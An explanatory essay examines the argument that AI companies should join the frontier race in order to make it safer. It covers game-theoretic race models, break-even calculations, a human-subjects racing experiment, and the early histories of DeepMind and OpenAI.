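# Joining the AI Race to Make It Safer: The Argument and Its Record

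## The argument for joining the race, and why critics call it a trap

Joining the AI race to make it safer is a strategy that several artificial intelligence companies and some of their funders have followed since the early 2010s. They believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction, but they build it because they expect that someone will do so anyway. They argue that it is better for the builders to be people who worry about the danger, and that those people can use the money, knowledge and influence they gain to make AI safe. Critics reply that every company that reasons this way adds another competitor to a race it considers dangerous.

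The race is over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. A handful of companies matter most:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit.
- Google DeepMind, which began as a London start-up in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei runs it.
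- Meta, the owner of Facebook.
- xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023.
- DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, two of the leading Chinese developers.

People in the field distinguish what a system can do (its capabilities) from how reliably it pursues what its developers or users intend (its alignment). The worry is that capabilities are advancing faster than alignment.

### Moloch

Critics often call the trap Moloch, a name from Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poetry, where Moloch is a devouring god who stands for what is monstrous in modern civilization. He uses it to mean competition in which each party, to get ahead, gives up something they all value, but none gains an advantage because the others give it up too. This is also called a multipolar trap.

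One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste, and earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699.

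Every other farmer has the same incentive to switch off the filter. With *k* farms polluting, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*, so a farmer gains $299 by switching off, whatever the others do. Once more than three hundred farms are polluting, the polluters themselves earn less than the $700 everyone started with, but no farmer would earn more by switching back on. In the story, Steve then asks the farmers to sign a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the others start switching off their filters again.

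The prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard puzzle and the first of Alexander's examples, has the same basic structure. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. With only two players, though, each knows who betrayed him and can retaliate if they meet again. On the lake, one farm's restraint is worth only a dollar to each neighbour, too little for anyone to bargain over, and a single holdout can start to undo a pact that 999 others have signed.

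Alexander's larger cases also involve selection. Some of the rats on his imaginary island give up making art to spend more time foraging. They survive a little better than the other rats, and after enough generations there is no art, even though the other rats never chose to give it up. Unlike the two prisoners, who betray each other once, competitors can repeat the process by finding new things to sacrifice.

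Alexander argues that people escape such traps mostly through coordination, meaning an agreement plus somebody able to enforce it. But he didn't expect coordination to keep up with technology, so his essay ends surprisingly close to the AI companies' own position. He thought people would soon build machines smarter than themselves, and he hoped for one that shared human values and pulled so far ahead that it could end the competition for good. "If it's on our side, it can kill Moloch dead," he wrote. He added that if several competing entities reached that point at once, humanity would be in far worse trouble.

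### The case for joining

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the argument by a company. Amodei restated and extended it in two essays in the autumn of 2026. The argument has six premises.

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever any one company does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Two months earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had written that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

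2. Who builds it affects how dangerous it is. Amodei objects to the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. Whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what it is doing inside, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers do seem to differ here, though from a low base. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their readiness to manage extreme risks. Anthropic came top with a D. Five of the seven got an F.

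3. Safety research needs frontier systems. Anthropic gave several reasons for this. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will also take large models. Renting access to somebody else's system isn't enough, according to Anthropic, because much of the work means opening up the model or retraining it.

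4. Frontier products pay for that research. Training these systems costs more than charity has been willing to cover, so the money has to come from customers and investors. There is plenty of it: Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

5. Leaders influence rivals and governments. Amodei calls this the race to the top: a leading developer with good safety practices pushes its competitors to adopt them. They can copy the techniques it publishes, and they have to match it if they want to hire the same people. A company that builds the systems can also tell governments what they do.

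6. A lead can later be spent on safety. A lead is the time a rival would need to match the most advanced developer's present system. A company that has one could slow or stop its capability work at the dangerous moment and use the time for alignment, which a company at the back of the field can't usefully do.

Someone could accept all six and still be wrong to join, because the decision depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference that joining makes compared with staying out. A company might build the safest models in the world but also cause everyone else's dangerous models to arrive two years sooner, and the second effect could easily be larger.

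### How joining could backfire

The oldest complaint is that joining the race speeds it up. A new frontier company hires researchers, buys chips and wins customers, and its rivals respond by spending more and releasing sooner. If it succeeds, investors look for similar companies to fund. Even if someone will build advanced AI anyway, a new entrant can make it arrive sooner. Companies have acknowledged this. Anthropic wrote in 2023 of a "difficult trade-off" between studying the most capable systems and hastening the development of dangerous ones, and Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

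He thinks the influence is worth it. Defenders can add that with several companies already racing, one more makes little difference. That may be true, but Steve could say the same about his dollar's worth of waste. The frontier also has far fewer companies than the lake has farms, so each one's share of the total is much bigger. Game theorists have tried to work out with formal models how much a careful entrant speeds up the others.

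METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the company had blacked out the causes of the speed-up partly because others could use them as a roadmap for going faster. A company that takes safety seriously is therefore producing knowledge that, by its own account, could speed up its rivals if it got out, though this evidence doesn't show how fast the field would move without Anthropic.

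A second mechanism is capability spillover, in which safety work also makes models more capable. A model that does what people ask is safer in one respect, and it is also a much better product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic acknowledged a long argument over whether this was "really" safety research, given that it makes money. The company answered that it was, because later safety methods grew out of it and developers who see that alignment pays will invest more in alignment. The technique can be both safety research and a commercial improvement, which makes it hard to measure how much safety a company has produced. It also leaves room for safetywashing, the presentation of capability gains or ordinary business as progress on safety.

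Money and competition also change the company itself. A developer whose models fall a few months behind may have to sell access to them at a loss while the leaders earn comfortable margins. The company therefore has to stay near the front to survive, and safety work competes with that effort for staff and computing power. This can happen without anyone becoming greedy. Alexander describes a garment maker who would like to pay his workers better but can't, because cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Competition also selects which companies remain, so those still at the frontier in ten years will be the ones that did what was needed to stay there.

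Quartz noted that Amodei himself has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", though it also read the essay in which he did so as a positioning statement by the head of a frontier laboratory. He answers the charge by saying that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission. That is the company's own account, and outsiders can check it only case by case.

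Finally, the safety dividend may keep being postponed. A company can plan to slow down next year, but by then a rival is still close behind and the systems are more powerful, which raises both the prize for being first and the danger of letting somebody careless get there first. The reason for joining the race has become a reason for not slowing down. Leads at the frontier are also thin, with no sign of the runaway winner Alexander describes. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian report drawing on the news agency AFP, reports that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and gives Anthropic's estimate that the big Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind it.

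Still, a lead can sometimes give a lab time for safety work. UA.News reported that late in 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, while smaller research runs continued. Six weeks is a noticeable part of a lead of a few months.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

Supporters of joining tend to treat this sentence as a fact, while critics tend to treat it as an excuse. Even if it is true, acting on it could have terrible results.

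In the lake example, each of the thousand farmers can truthfully say that the water will be filthy even if he keeps his filter on, because the other 999 have theirs off. When all of them act on this, they earn nothing. But the claim doesn't hold for the group, because if all of them kept their filters on, the water would be clean and each would earn $700. An AI company may likewise be right that its withdrawal would change little. Its rivals say the same, and the claim is true for each partly because the others believe it.

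Risk can increase step by step in the same way. Suppose a company thinks its rivals' conduct already carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that skipping a round of testing would add one percentage point while improving its own odds of winning. It trusts itself more than it trusts them, so it accepts the extra risk. The next company then starts from 11%. Each increase looks small compared with the danger the others have already created, but after enough of them the total is higher than any company would have chosen at the outset.

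The argument for joining assumes that a company can't change how the other players behave. Sometimes that is reasonable, since one start-up can't bind Google or China. But a company that gains influence by joining might use it to get everyone bound at once. Amodei has moved in this direction. In 2026 he came out for pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast frontier capabilities advance, and UA.News quotes him saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. Alexander also proposes an agreement with somebody to enforce it.

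### Whether there is a trap at all

All of this assumes that the developers would rather go slower. They may instead think that the risk is low, or that cured diseases and great wealth are worth it. In that case nobody is sacrificing anything they value, and what critics call Moloch is an ordinary disagreement about facts and priorities. The developers also have a strong private reason to avoid a catastrophe, since they would die in it along with everyone else. Some political pressures also favor slowing down, because a politician who delays AI with export controls or regulation gets the credit, while everybody waits longer for new medicines.

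Critics reply that a company weighs only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already creating, but keeps most of the gain from being ahead. A chief executive can be alarmed by the total danger and still conclude that each further step makes sense for the company, even though the company would also suffer in a catastrophe.

One way to test who is right is to look at what developers lobby for. Developers who felt trapped would lobby for limits on everyone while still moving as fast as they could, whereas those who thought the pace was fine would have no reason to ask for limits. For years there was little such lobbying. By the end of 2026, however, Amodei had proposed federal legislation that would pace the frontier and set speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and OpenAI's leaders, UA.News reported, had suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence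 could become. METR's finding that Anthropic had meanwhile doubled its speed fits the trapped pattern fairly well. The same evidence also fits a less flattering explanation, since established companies can gain from rules that newcomers struggle to meet.

Amodei thinks advanced AI can be safe and its benefits very large, and even he doesn't claim he would rather nobody built it. If developers like him are in a trap, it concerns how fast they build AI. Whether to build it at all is mostly an ordinary disagreement between them and their critics.

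## What race models and an experiment predict when a careful developer enters

Researchers have built formal models of AI races since at least 2013. None includes exactly the company that supporters of joining have in mind, one that enters an ongoing race because it is more careful than the firms already in it. Several come close, and where their predictions differ, it is usually possible to see why.

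### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

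Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the stronger one be ahead by ∆. If the stronger team chooses safety *s* and the weaker team lets it win, the weaker team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − ∆, and it can then expect almost *s* − ∆. So it will overtake if

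*s* − ∆ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > ∆/*e*.

The stronger team therefore can't raise its safety above ∆/*e* without losing the race. It has no reason to go lower, since it already wins at that level and less safety would only endanger its own project. The winner's safety is therefore ∆/*e*, or 1 if that fraction exceeds 1.

In this model, disaster is most likely when the race is close and the rivals are bitter enemies. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 lowers that chance to 40%. With enmity at 0.5, the smaller lead gives a 60% chance of disaster and the larger lead gives complete safety.

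Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They thought the second case was fairly close to the state of AI research at the time, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In that case every team chooses the same safety level. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with *n* teams happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). More teams means less safety, because each team wins less often and its own safety cuts can cause a disaster only if it wins.

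The table works out their formulas for maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

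In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much capability matters for winning.

The teams in the model differ only in capability. They have the same enmity and set their safety levels in the same way, so the model doesn't directly cover the entry of a more careful team. A new company counts as one more team, and adding a team usually raises the risk.

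The two-team derivation can be extended to teams with different levels of enmity, a refinement Armstrong and colleagues mentioned but didn't pursue. The weaker team decides whether to overtake, so the *e* in ∆/*e* is the weaker team's enmity. A careful leader with a ruthless rival close behind is therefore no safer than a ruthless leader would be in the same position. A careful team does more good in second place, because it would be glad to see the leader succeed, which gives the leader room to be careful. This complicates the argument that careful developers should be in the lead.

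### When entry pays

A simpler calculation, with made-up numbers, can include a careful entrant directly. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if some other company wins the race and 15% if the careful one does. If the careful company enters and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls to

⅓ × 15% + ⅔ × 30% = 25%.

Entry has cut the risk by five percentage points. But if the new competitor also makes everyone hurry, and this adds five points to both figures, the risk returns to 30% and entry has no net effect. Any larger speed-up makes entry harmful.

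In general, a careful company's entry reduces risk if the speed-up adds less risk than *p*(*R* − *r*), where *p* is the careful company's chance of winning, *R* is the risk if a rival wins and *r* is the risk if the careful company wins.

| Chance of winning | Risk if a rival wins | Risk if the careful company wins | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 15% | 5 points |
| 1 in 2 | 30% | 15% | 7.5 points |
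| 1 in 10 | 30% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 5% | 8.3 points |
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 25% | 1.7 points |
| 1 in 3 | 60% | 30% | 10 points |

If a careful company's entry speeds up the race, the haste adds risk no matter who wins, but the company's extra care reduces risk only if it wins. Founders are also likely to overestimate both their chance of winning and how much safer they are, and the two errors multiply. A company that thinks it has an even chance of winning and a 15-point safety advantage will accept a speed-up that adds as much as 7.5 points of risk. If its true chance is one in five and its true advantage is five points, its entry reduces overall risk only if the speed-up adds less than one point.

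Which developer the company beats also matters. If most of its wins are ones the most careful existing developer would otherwise have had, perhaps because it hired that developer's staff, then *R* should be that developer's risk, not the industry average. With an *R* of 18%, the five points in the first row fall to one.

Amodei's "race to the top" would have the opposite effect. Suppose the entrant's example lowers the risk by three points when a rival wins. The break-even figure in the first row would then rise from five points to seven. For a company with a one-in-ten chance of winning, it would rise from 1.5 points to 4.2. Companies that are unlikely to win should therefore base their case mainly on their influence on rivals.

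Nobody knows the true values of the inputs. The speed-up is the hardest to guess. It depends on how the other companies respond to a new competitor, and the 2026 models are mostly about that response.

### How rivals respond

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

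They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI, counting the chance of catastrophe, turns from positive to negative for the firms. The firms race even then. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

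This supports the critics, but another of their results supports the careful entrant. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. For similar reasons, according to the University of Chicago account, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome by making private firms more cautious. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry helps only "in some environments".

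This result comes closest to a direct answer. An entrant that divides its resources as everybody else does makes the race worse, while one that has committed to staying slow may make it better. A public project could make that commitment more easily than a company, because it needn't sell anything to survive. A company has to persuade rivals that it will stay slow even after raising money from people who want it to win, and rivals have no reason to slow down until they believe it.

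### Whether a shared catastrophe restrains anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a great danger may not stop the race by itself, because each player's decision may not depend on the catastrophe.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies are racing for a prize worth 100, which the first to deploy wins unless there is a catastrophe. No matter which deploys first, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 1,000. The first company can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230, and the second can expect −0.3 × 1,000 = −300. Being first is better by 70. If the catastrophe costs 10,000 instead, the figures become −2,930 and −3,000, and being first is still better by 70.

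Tan calls the set of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. By the same calculation, the prize would have to be worth about 429 for deployment to break even if a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, and about 4,290 if it meant a loss of 10,000. The companies will race for any prize above zero, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range of prizes for which they race at an expected loss. Tan thinks smaller disasters wouldn't deter them either, because the winner would still take everything.

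The calculation changes if one company is more careful than its rival. If the risk is 15% when the careful company deploys first and 30% when its rival does, coming first is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65 to the careful company, and coming second is worth −300. Its advantage from winning grows from 70 to 235, or to 1,585 if a catastrophe costs 10,000. So the more a careful company fears the catastrophe, the harder it will race. That may be sensible if the company is right that it is more careful. But if each company believes it is the careful one, greater fear makes all of them go faster.

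Tan proposes two remedies: making developers legally liable for unsafe deployment, and sharing the winner's gains so that coming second isn't ruinous. Tan argues that the prospect of liability would make developers more careful even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because they can't know beforehand whether a failure will be survivable.

The result depends on the rival going ahead whatever anyone else does. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can settle on restraint when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that restraint is also possible during a race.

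The model has two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a standstill to a maximum. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and public institutions, advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some chance per unit of time (a hazard) of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

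Suppose, again with invented figures, that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms develop at maximum speed, and that safety advances at half that speed. If the firms start level with the safety threshold and keep pace with it, profits grow by 10% a year without any risk. Racing adds 10 percentage points to annual growth, so if it carries a constant yearly chance of disaster, both firms are better off keeping pace once that chance is above 10%. Each firm may still be tempted to pull ahead on its own, so the equilibrium can be either racing or keeping pace.

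Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, the firms race. In a middle range, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, racing stops being an equilibrium, meaning one firm would do better by slowing down even if the other didn't. Patience and faster safety progress also favor pacing, although even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

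They reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan because they treat holding back differently. Their firms reduce the danger to themselves by slowing down, and each can watch the other and respond. In Tan's race, the rival deploys anyway, so waiting gives no protection. The real race could resemble either, depending partly on whether companies believe their competitors would stop if they did.

The two papers that consider information also disagree. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before anybody notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose once and cannot react, so knowledge can only change how much they cut corners on safety, whereas firms that can respond to each other can use what they learn to keep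 a bargain.

The two firms in this model are alike, so again neither is the careful one. Fudenberg and Koh say that pacing would be easier if the firms took account of harm to society as well as their lost profits. A careful company might also help by doing safety research that moves the threshold faster. But the model takes the threshold's speed as given, so it can't show whether a company could do that without also advancing capabilities.

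### Putting sizes on the forces

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure what drives the race. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of its output.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, while 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that goes slower reaches each dangerous stage better prepared. It also spends longer at that stage, but in the main version of the model the preparation matters more.

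Gan asks how much safety a lab would want in return for one more month of delay. If an industry-wide rule delayed every lab equally, the only loss would be getting the rewards a month later, discounted at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the total hazard over the whole period by that much.

A lab acting alone wants far more, and Gan separates two reasons. With *N* labs, each counts only one *N*th of the danger that its speed creates, because its rivals bear the rest. A lab that slows down also loses some of its chance at the commercial prize. Together these raise the amount it demands to

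*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. For three labs, Gan uses *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the industry as a whole would ask for. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, ignoring the danger to rivals for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

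Gan's main scenario gives these results:

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap. If labs first start counting all the danger their own research creates, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The two causes multiply each other, so neither has an independent share.

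Gan also assumed the most important numbers. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. When the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the gap. When the starting risk is below about 12%, no version of the contest reproduces the assumed race. The direction of these results is therefore more believable than their size.

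In Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A third lab adds 22 percentage points, far more than the five that cancelled the benefit in the break-even example, while a fourth adds only six. That smaller increase gives some support to defenders who think one more company makes little difference in a crowded field. But the increase is small partly because four labs already devote 95% of their computing power to capabilities and can't race any harder.

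Gan also works out what happens when one of three labs slows almost to a stop. Its rivals ease off from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The remaining risk is slightly higher than the 53% for a race between two labs, but the model is too rough for a four-point difference to mean much, so a third lab that enters and then barely competes leaves the risk about where it would have been without it. In the model, the slow lab also does no extra safety research that the others could use, though such research is much of what a careful company claims to offer.

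In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a cautious lab depends on how the market divides its rewards. A small amount of restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if the prize is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, expect rivals to follow a cautious firm.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord leaves the companies free to choose their speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. Even if audits raised the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by putting all the rest into capabilities, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the risk would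 fall to about 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits work.

A more surprising result is that labs would also slow to the common-rule pace if they published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign competitors can read them too, so this is more a thought experiment than a policy.

### People playing the race for money

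Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. The players in each pair ran competing companies.

In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. This risk rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

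In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who are always safe end up with 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it even in the 90% group. If both are always unsafe, they can expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, slightly more than if both were always safe, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

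The players hardly responded to that difference. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no such effect. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction. The 10% group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But they added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for things like nationality and how the race was going. Players' general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

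The other player's previous choice mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This fits the worry that one company's corner-cutting spreads to others, but it is a correlation the researchers looked for after their original predictions had failed.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing unsafe development next, so players who were behind were more likely to choose it. This result was barely statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). It didn't hold among players whose own last choice had been unsafe. The experiment is thin evidence that falling behind makes people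 take more risks, though that may well be true.

The experiment didn't vary the amount of competition either. Every player had exactly one rival, so the results can't show how people would have behaved alone or with a third company in the race. The setback also hit only the winner who had taken the risks, whereas the danger that worries AI developers would hit everyone.

### From players to companies

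The players in these models have a single goal and pursue it consistently, while a real frontier lab has investors, employees who can leave and governments that can intervene. The labs in Gan's model gain nothing from selling services during the race, but the argument for joining relies on revenue to pay for a careful company's safety research. The models also leave out the possibility that an entrant inspires imitators or persuades a government to regulate the other labs.

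Nobody can also tell from a lab's behavior whether its victory would carry a 15% or a 28% risk of catastrophe, yet the break-even figure in the example falls from five points at the lower risk to less than one at the higher. Outsiders can observe how rivals' spending, release dates and safety practices changed after a careful company arrived, but they have to guess what would have happened without it.

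## DeepMind and OpenAI: laboratories founded to reach advanced AI first and safely

DeepMind and OpenAI each set out to build general AI before anybody less careful could. OpenAI's founders started it largely because they didn't trust Google, which by then owned DeepMind.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when few researchers took the goal of human-level AI seriously. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. Hassabis made safety a founding condition, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarises remarks by his biographer.

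A laboratory with hardly any competitors could reasonably plan on a long lead and use it for safety work. Scott Alexander recalled in 2023 that people worried about AI in the early 2010s had hoped for roughly this outcome, in which DeepMind would work slowly and without hype and there would be no race.

But DeepMind needed money, and not every investor shared the founders' fears. It raised £2 million early on, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Peter Thiel, who provided £1.4 million of that, had said in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about superhuman technology taking too long to arrive.

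Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. The sale reportedly came with a condition that Google create an ethics board, though Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* couldn't establish who would sit on it or when anyone would have to consult it. Three years later the Guardian was still asking *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

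According to Futurism's summary, 1843 later reported that Hassabis had secured a stronger arrangement, an ethics board that he and his original team, rather than Google, controlled. Such a board could protect DeepMind's decisions from Google's commercial interests, but nobody outside DeepMind could have used it to check the founders.

The founders also wanted a more autonomous legal structure within Google. According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis told his staff in the spring of 2021 that talks about this had ended and that a board of mainly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, sat on the board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join it.

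Executives can still stop a dangerous project, and Google's money and computers helped keep DeepMind at the frontier. But DeepMind gave Google control in 2014, before its systems were powerful enough for oversight to matter much. After that, it needed Google's agreement to have an independent board.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Much of OpenAI's early history is known because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024, and the case made years of private emails public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

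A month later Altman had a plan to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. The researchers would earn well, but their pay wouldn't depend on what they built. By November Altman was proposing bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that endangered humanity.

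So the founders had thought about money and control from the start, but Altman didn't ask in his first email what Google would do once it had a rival.

Musk's fear of Google was personal. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was the plaintiff and was recalling a conversation from eleven years earlier, but his emails from the time are consistent with his account. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had also suggested calling the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand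 This Week*.

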